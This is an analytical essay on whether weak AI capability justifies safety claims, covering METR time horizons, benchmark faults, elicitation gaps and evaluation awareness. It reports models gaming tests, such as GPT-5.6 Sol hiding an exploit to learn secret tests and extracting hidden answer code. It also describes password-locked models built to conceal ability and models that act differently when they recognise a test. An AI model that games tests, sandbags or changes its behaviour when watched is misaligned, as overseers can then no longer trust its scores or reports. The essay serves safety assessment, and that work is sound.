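They also argue that organisations adopt AI slowly, especially where errors are costly. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. A system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paperclips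 quickly, its owners would shut it down long before they put it in charge of anything more important.

Their third argument is that defences matter more than the system's level. An attacker might scan social media, pick a target at a company, write a persuasive email that tricks them into giving up a password, and then use the password. Nothing in a request to write the email shows whether it is for marketing or fraud, so restricting the model does little good. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor would deal with biological risks in a similar way, by screening what people buy. They add that defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

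This is a strong argument against the idea that a capable system would quickly gain power through ordinary business use. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker doesn't need approval from a body like a hospital's safety board. We can also infer little about the most careless adopter from average adoption rates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a failure of control at an obscure company might lead to catastrophe, though they call that risk speculative, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. The email example also supports the opposing view, because a mediocre system can do most of an attack that consists of ordinary tasks.

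The case for viewing AI as normal technology also doesn't support calling a particular system safe because it is weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes it as strange that people moved towards this view after GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product provides little evidence about where AI is heading.

### Reliability over long projects

Some of the worst harms would take weeks or months of work while people tried to stop it, and AI systems tend to lack the reliability and judgement this requires. If a project has *n* steps that must all succeed, each with probability *r*, the project succeeds with probability *r*^*n*. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step project succeeds 36% of the time and a 100-step project 0.6% of the time. At 99%, a 100-step project succeeds 37% of the time.

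*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) supports this objection. It evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Even much more accurate models gave different results from one run to the next, did worse when someone reworded a request, and often failed to recognise when they were likely to succeed. MIRI accepts part of the objection. It says that long projects in a changing world require skill at anticipating obstacles and a tendency to persist, and that an AI's resistance to human interference may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than people.

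The formula assumes that a single failure ends the project. If the system notices each failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, each step's success rate rises from 95% to 99.75%, and a 100-step project succeeds 78% of the time. Recovery is harder against an opponent, since one failed attempt may expose the attacker, and easier with a human accomplice who checks the work at each stage. Unreliability protects only against harms that need sustained success. When an error causes the harm, as in the CrowdStrike outage, an unreliable system is more dangerous than a reliable one.

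### A worked threat model

Goemans and colleagues describe a threat by specifying who acts, by what means and against what target. Suppose an untrained person wants to use an AI system to disrupt a public service by breaking into its computers. The next table divides the attack into five steps and gives each an invented probability of success, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | The system | The person | Chance that the two together succeed |
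| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a target | Can do it | Can do it | 100% |
| Find a weakness in its computers | Usually can | Cannot | 90% |
| Use the weakness to get in | Succeeds once in ten attempts | Cannot | 96%, with 30 attempts |
| Obtain money, accounts and equipment | Cannot | Usually can | 90% |
| Stay hidden for weeks while defenders search | Almost always fails | Cannot | 1% |

Neither could carry out the attack alone. Together they can do everything except stay hidden, and multiplying the five probabilities gives them a 0.8% chance of success. If they became perfect at the first four steps, the chance would rise only to 1%. If they instead had a 50% chance of staying hidden, it would rise to 39%. Whether the system is judged dangerous therefore depends almost entirely on the weakest step that no one else can do for it, and an average of its abilities would hide this.

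The verdict can also change while the system stays the same. An experienced criminal might join the attackers, or the target might have nobody watching its network. A faster attack might do its damage within an hour, so the attackers wouldn't need to stay hidden for weeks. Staying hidden is hard only because defenders are searching, so the verdict depends partly on the defenders, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

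An assessor may not know which steps are hard. In a February 2026 Transformer article, Celia Ford writes that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

### When weakness does imply safety

An AI system is too weak to cause a particular harm if every realistic route to that harm includes a step the system cannot complete, even with many attempts or with help from users, hired experts or other software.

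A system may be too weak to cause one scale of damage but not another, so a claim that it is too weak to be dangerous has to specify the harm. Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Covering every realistic route is harder. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a cyber safety case that considers only monetary harms and so could miss an attack that causes little financial loss but closes a hospital. Goemans and colleagues think that assessors can list the main conventional cyberattacks from past experience, but may be unable to foresee new kinds. They therefore propose monitoring how people use the system after release and revising the safety case if something unexpected happens.

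The verdict also applies only to a particular setting, because new access can give a system new ways to cause harm. Google DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail.

Finally, a judgment that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an expiry date. Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below its alert threshold, any models it develops before the next regular tests will too. But the reviewers point out that developers are working to add the missing abilities, since a model is more useful when it is aware of its own situation. They want a safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. Barrett and colleagues planned for this in their safety case for a fictional robot maker. They argue that its coding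 agent is unable to sabotage the company's code, but they also rely on checks that catch harmful code and on physical controls on the robot. They expect future versions of the safety case to drop the argument that the agent is incapable of sabotage.

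## Benchmarks and timed tasks: what low scores show

To find out whether an AI system can complete a dangerous step, developers usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarks supply most of the evidence for the score premise. A system may score badly because it can't do the tasks, but also because of faulty marking, too few attempts by the testers, or a scoring rule that gives no credit for nearly completing a task. Other faults inflate the scores of weak systems.

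A percentage score on a benchmark doesn't show how an AI system compares with people unless people took the same test. METR's time horizon includes this comparison, because METR rates the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a skilled person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

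1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
2. It chooses a harness for the model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks.
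3. It runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, then looks for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of its allowance of text.
4. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

chance of success = σ(*b*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* controls how quickly the chance of success falls with each doubling of task length. The 80% time horizon is shorter than *H* by 1.39/*b* doublings, because σ(1.39) is 80%.

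A model can complete some tasks that are much longer than its time horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a *b* of 0.69. Its 80% horizon is then two doublings shorter, at 3 hours. On the same curve, it completes 33% of 24-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks, which take a person more than a working week.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. For example, METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An assessor who knows only the horizon therefore doesn't know whether the model always completes a particular dangerous task of that length.

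METR compares AI systems with professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years' experience on average. They start each task unfamiliar with the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would, and METR thinks that experts who already knew the project would be faster. The tasks are self-contained computer work that a program can mark. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

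The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons from METR's chart:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Horizons on the chart had been doubling roughly every four months.

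### Tasks that need judgement

METR has since moved to harder tasks. It used five in its September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5, according to its summary of that evaluation (2026). One was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reportedly puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker where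 the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A likely reason is the way developers train these models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

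These results support the view that AI systems can't yet do AI research without people. They are less informative about how far away that is, because a score of zero on test design is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. The zero would mean much less if METR's staff also rejected most tests that outside researchers proposed.

The gap in judgement matters less for some other harms, such as hacking. Someone breaking into a computer quickly finds out whether the attempt worked, so much hacking resembles the tasks on which models are improving fastest.

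### How precise the estimates are

METR's January 2026 version of the test had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, according to METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026). The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Lee points out that its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. The estimate later fell to 12 hours, presumably in part because METR corrected its statistics. METR reported in March 2026 that this correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to such statistical choices.

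The interval widens at the top because METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only by finding tasks it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the longest take people only about 30 hours. Longer tasks are hard to add. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could leave their jobs for a month to do it.

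A claim that a model can't do a task has to hold at the upper end of the interval. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that it could not manage a 50-hour project, because METR's data are also compatible with a horizon of 66 hours. A short horizon is usually easier to trust, because the test contains plenty of tasks that a weak model fails. GPT-4's estimate of four minutes could be somewhat wrong, but not by so much that GPT-4 could do a day's work.

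The trend is less certain than a straight line on a chart suggests. The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. The time premise depends on future horizons, so a good fit to past ones gives it little support.

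#### Errors in the human times

The human times may be wrong too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. If every recorded time were three times too long, every horizon would be three times too long as well, but the doubling time would stay the same. If the factor were larger for longer tasks, both the horizons and the doubling time would be wrong.

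METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded, although people fail long tasks too. In a comment on the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, its author argues for measuring horizons relative to people. METR's method requires the same success rate at every task length, which the author thinks probably understates progress. The author accepts that horizons are quite sensitive to the human times, but found that a stronger human baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

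#### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR's summary (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

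An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and three fail:

- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%.
- If cheating counts as success, it is 70%.
- If the testers discard the runs with cheating, it is four out of seven, or 57%.

There is no single right way to score a run in which the model cheated. The model might also have been able to do the task honestly, and nobody knows how often that is the case. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether the model can write the software, but it could hide the most important result for someone assessing danger, because a model that finds a hole in the test environment and extracts protected code has shown some skill at hacking.

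### Faulty tests

Some benchmarks mark correct answers wrong. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that developers used for years, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so Lee puts the highest honest score at around 93%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, which left it about three points to gain, rather than the almost ten implied by a ceiling of 100%.

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software and checks each fix by running tests on the code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

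Faults like these matter more as models improve. A model that fails most of a benchmark is mostly failing sound questions, so correcting the answer key won't change its score much. Once a model can answer nearly all the sound questions, a large share of its remaining failures may be on broken ones. An assessor who cites a strong model's remaining failures as proof of its limits should therefore read some of those questions first.

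Other faults can make scores too high. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training, so they may have remembered solutions instead of working them out. Code can also pass a test without being good enough to use. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study of code that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the code that passed the benchmark's tests. METR concluded that taking benchmark scores at face value could lead people to overestimate how useful agents are without better elicitation or human feedback.

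Witkin makes a similar complaint about METR's own tasks, drawing on METR's published list of how they differ from real work. A program must be able to mark the answer, which leaves little room for value judgements. The model doesn't have to work with or against anyone else and rarely has to be careful with a limited resource, and few tasks punish mistakes. He concludes that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or threaten their lives. That goes too far, since doing a 12-hour programming task is a real ability even if most jobs require others. But he is right that a long horizon doesn't show that a model could do the job of the person whose time METR measured.

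In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that the 50% success rate is a low bar. He writes that Mythos Preview may have come close to exhausting METR's tasks at that level, but that plenty of room remains at 80% and more at 95%. This objection is serious for an employer, but much less so for an attacker who can keep trying after failed attempts.

### Success rates inside AI companies

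The best evidence that benchmarks overstate ability comes from AI companies' own research. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares METR-style estimates with data on how often AI agents succeed at real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Naam puts the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

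METR hasn't measured horizons for many of the newest models, so Naam's comparison predicts them from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. Extending that relationship gives estimates of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its real figure.

Part of the gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. Naam notes that a specialist may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If researchers at OpenAI and Google judge task lengths by their own speed, that could explain a factor of ten. The remaining factor of three or four would then come from the messiness of real work and errors in the prediction.

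OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. Fitting METR's kind of curve through them, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, produces the horizons in the last two rows of this table:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
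| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecast. But the fitted curve may exaggerate the difference, because it has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit long and short tasks separately. METR warned in a January 2026 note that when a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model has got no worse at short tasks. The 80% figures in the table are also extrapolations to tasks much shorter than two hours.

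OpenAI's averages cover very different kinds of work. In one breakdown, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

Naam is probably right that time horizons exaggerate what agents can do alone in a research laboratory. This supports a developer's claim that a model can't automate AI research today better than another benchmark would. It doesn't support the time premise, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled between March and October. It also has little bearing on misuse, because OpenAI's figures measure how often agents finished the work alone, and an attacker supervising an agent can step in when it gets stuck.

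### What repeated failure can rule out

Testers often report that a model never succeeded at a dangerous task. How reassuring this is depends on how many times they tried. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the testers can't exclude with 95% confidence:

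*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten failures in a row, the upper limit on a model's success rate is 26%, at 95% confidence. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten times running about 6% of the time. A best guess would be lower than 26%. Someone who started out thinking every success rate equally likely would, after ten failures, give the next attempt a 1 in 12 chance of success.

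An attacker may make more attempts than the testers did. The last column of the next table gives the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, assuming the true success rate is the highest that the testers could not rule out.

| Failures in a row during testing | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of success in 100 further attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 39% | Over 99.9% |
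| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

METR runs a model six times on each task. That is enough to estimate a horizon, because METR combines the results of many tasks, but six failures on one task are weak evidence that the model can't do it. To show by this method that an attacker's chance of success is below 10%, testers need to see about 28 failures for every attempt the attacker will make. This quickly becomes impractical for a task that takes hours of computing.

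The table assumes independent attempts, so it overstates the chance that a model will eventually complete a task for which it lacks a necessary skill. But a tester who has seen only a few failures can't distinguish a task the model will never complete from one it completes 5% of the time.

It is also optimistic to assume that an attacker will use the model the same way the testers did. Even 3,000 failures are evidence only about the harness and instructions used in the tests, and a better harness can raise the success rate.

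### Credit for partial progress

Testers can learn more from a failure if they record how far the model got. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview then finished the whole attack in three runs out of ten. If the institute had counted only finished attacks, a model that got halfway would have received the same score as one that completed no steps.

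A calculation shows why a score for finished attacks can rise so suddenly. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure. A model that succeeds at 87% of steps finishes all 32 steps about 1% of the time, so ten runs would probably all fail. At 96% per step, it finishes 27% of the time. The average number of steps completed would rise from about 6.6 to about 17.5 over the same period, giving the testers some warning.

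Partial progress can also mislead, because real steps are not equally hard. A model might complete 16 steps easily but lack the skill that the 17th requires. Or it might be stuck on a single obstacle but able to do everything after it, so one small improvement or a hint from a person would let it finish. Testers can distinguish these cases by starting the model at later points in the attack. Mythos Preview succeeded three times, but with only ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

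METR has tried a different kind of graded score, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper for budgets below this level, but not above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 the contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, though it considered this figure very uncertain.

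METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were still the better investment above a few thousand dollars. All six models would have failed a test that required a 5% improvement, and the results would not have shown the difference between the older and newer models.

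## Experiments on how much tests understate ability

A model may score low because of how testers used it, even though it can do better. The elicitation gap is the difference between how the model performed on a test and what it can do. Nobody can measure this gap directly, because that would require knowing the best result anyone could ever get from the model. But researchers can run the same model in two ways and compare the scores. If one way scores 20 points higher, the gap under the other was at least 20 points.

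Assessors also need to define what a system "can do". *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a capability as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt as reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French-English dictionary is not. This definition leaves out abilities that take a little fine-tuning to bring out, but an assessor of danger has to count those too if the developer publishes the model's weights. The assessor should also count what the model can do with a dictionary if an attacker could easily get one.

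### How testers get more from a model

Testers have five main ways to raise a score without waiting for a better model:

- **Prompting** changes the instructions. Testers can add worked examples or describe what a good answer looks like. Irrelevant details can matter as well. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.
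- **Tools** do the work that a model does badly. A model that makes mistakes when it multiplies long numbers can write a short program to multiply them.
- **Computation at run time** lets a model reason for longer before it answers, so it can notice an error and try another approach.
- **Repeated attempts** help if someone can pick out the good ones. A program can often do this for code. For questions that nobody can check, testers can take the most common answer.
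- **Fine-tuning** changes the model itself, by training it on examples of the task or rewarding it for success.

Taking a model's most common answer can work well even when most of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. If it answers 25 times, the most common answer will almost always be right. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer half the time, taking the most common answer lowers its score.

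In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues expressed such gains as the increase in training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount. If ten times as much computation adds 10 points and a better prompt adds 7, the prompt is worth about a fivefold increase, because 10^0.7 is about 5. They estimated from published results that most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

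Those figures come from much weaker models than today's. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so prompting them to do so probably helps less than it did. The gains from different techniques also don't simply multiply, since two techniques that correct the same mistakes help little more than one does. The low cost still matters because people who could never afford to train a frontier model can afford to improve one.

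### One model, two harnesses

Harnesses can still make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what is in the model's input.

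The foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the Standard harness doesn't favour any company's models. If every company used its own features, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or better software around it.

That is a good reason to use the lower score for ranking models, but not for judging what GPT-6 Astra can do, since the model solved nearly everything when it had suitable software. An assessor who saw only the Standard result would have concluded that the model was well below human level on this test. However, the 37-point difference is specific to ARC-AGI-3, and the same features might add little on a short task where the model has no trouble keeping track of its input.

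### Recovering a hidden ability

Comparing two harnesses can't reveal an ability that both of them miss. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose full ability they knew. They trained a model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the full performance without using the password. In the coding experiment, a model with seven billion parameters imitated one with one billion.

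Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually recovered the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of it, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one group of problems also recovered performance on others, including some that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a different password.

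Training on examples from a weaker model worked less well. The trained model did better than its teacher but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it was trained on. It also fell short of its full ability at explaining mistakes in code, even with good examples, probably because it could not imitate them well. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability, provided the model's starting attempts were good enough.

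These results are encouraging for testing whether a model can do something that people already do well, but much less so for the higher capability thresholds, where developers now make most of their inability arguments. Nobody can write demonstrations of a weapon design or research method that no person has thought of, and judging a model's attempts may take months. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task.

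The experiments also used small models that had no aims of their own. Researchers had trained these models to conceal abilities, so more training might remove the concealment unusually easily. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues built the concealment into some models from the start of training and got broadly similar results. But fine-tuning a model to remove concealment doesn't show what it could do with a better harness or after a very large training run.

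### *Frontier Lag*: old models in new papers

People outside AI companies often judge the technology by academic research, which has its own elicitation gap. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited that research in May 2026 and revised their results in September. They searched an academic database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law, coding, education or science. For 4,766 papers, it could also read the full text. Gringras and Salahshoor labelled a sample of papers themselves to check the model's work.

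For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far the strongest model tested was behind the best model available at the time.

| What they measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Median distance behind the best available model | 10.45 index points |
| Growth of that distance | 4.07 points a year |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about AI in general | 52.5% |
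| Abstracts on reasoning models that specify whether reasoning was on | 2.2% |
| Full texts on reasoning models that specify whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Full texts on models able to use tools that specify whether they had any | 5.6% |

A distance of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the 10.45 figure depends heavily on a guess about when the tests were run. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the other tests were run 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median distance to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52 points. The typical paper therefore seems to have tested a model that was already behind, though perhaps only slightly. Many papers also said only that they had tested "ChatGPT",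 which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as an early version of GPT-3.5. When they assigned versions by date instead, the median distance was 9.01 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any tests with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have used weaker models than papers with positive ones, but the estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, which is small enough to be chance. This counts against the idea that sceptical papers are sceptical mainly because they tested older models.

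The audit casts more doubt on how people use these papers. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, and a news story then reports that "AI" does. The study may be accurate about GPT-4o mini, but a policymaker who reads the story learns nothing about the best systems. By strict criteria, 8.9% of the papers expected to include a human comparison had three faults: a model at least 12 points behind, weak or undisclosed elicitation, and a general claim about AI without a human comparison. Under a looser definition, which required only the general claim or the missing comparison, the share was 36.8%.

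To illustrate how such choices add up, they started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and estimated that nine downgrades, such as removing tools or reasoning, would lower it to 9.9%. This is a weak estimate of the elicitation gap, because only three of the nine steps came from measurements on that benchmark, and each of those three also involved a switch to an older model. The arithmetic is still sound, since nine choices that each preserve 90% of a model's performance would together leave only 39% if the losses are independent.

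### How often models recognise a test

Even a well-designed harness can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a model can tell a test from real use and whether it tends to do so unprompted. A model might answer correctly when asked whether it is in a test, but never consider the question otherwise.

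An early study, *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, had models and people label scenarios by whether they looked like tests. The average correlation between their labels was 0.8. The people often disagreed with one another, so the correlation shows that models had a similar sense of what looks artificial, but it is weaker evidence of how often they were right.

METR looked at a much wider range of tests in a note of 16 November 2026. Its researchers had AI agents investigate 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish capability tests from alignment tests. They often recognized that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, a trap designed to elicit misbehavior. To hide only its dangerous abilities, a model would have to make a different distinction, between dangerous-capability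 tests and ordinary ones.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI also finds that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, because the models notice invented data or tools that give inconsistent replies. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

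Training can contribute to this. OpenAI found that during some of the reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities, o3 and later models reasoned more about how someone would grade or monitor them. The increase appeared in both capability and alignment tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a more specific cause, which is training on material that resembles the tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios that closely resembled some of its training material, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training.

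Counting such remarks misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a second model judged that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages depend on how well the tools read the model and how well the second model interprets their output. They also come from audits of behaviour, so they may not apply to tests of biology or hacking.

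### How recognition changes results

cheema objects that Anthropic did not report the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a fair complaint, because a model that recognises a test might try harder, behave more cautiously or carry on as before.

An AI system sometimes does worse in a test because it misunderstands what the testers want. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether an agent respects a warning it meets while working. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

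Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for an attack and ignored it. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the instructions, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its success considerably, and telling it the wrong one lowered it considerably. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, so the size of the original gap is less certain than the effect of these instructions.

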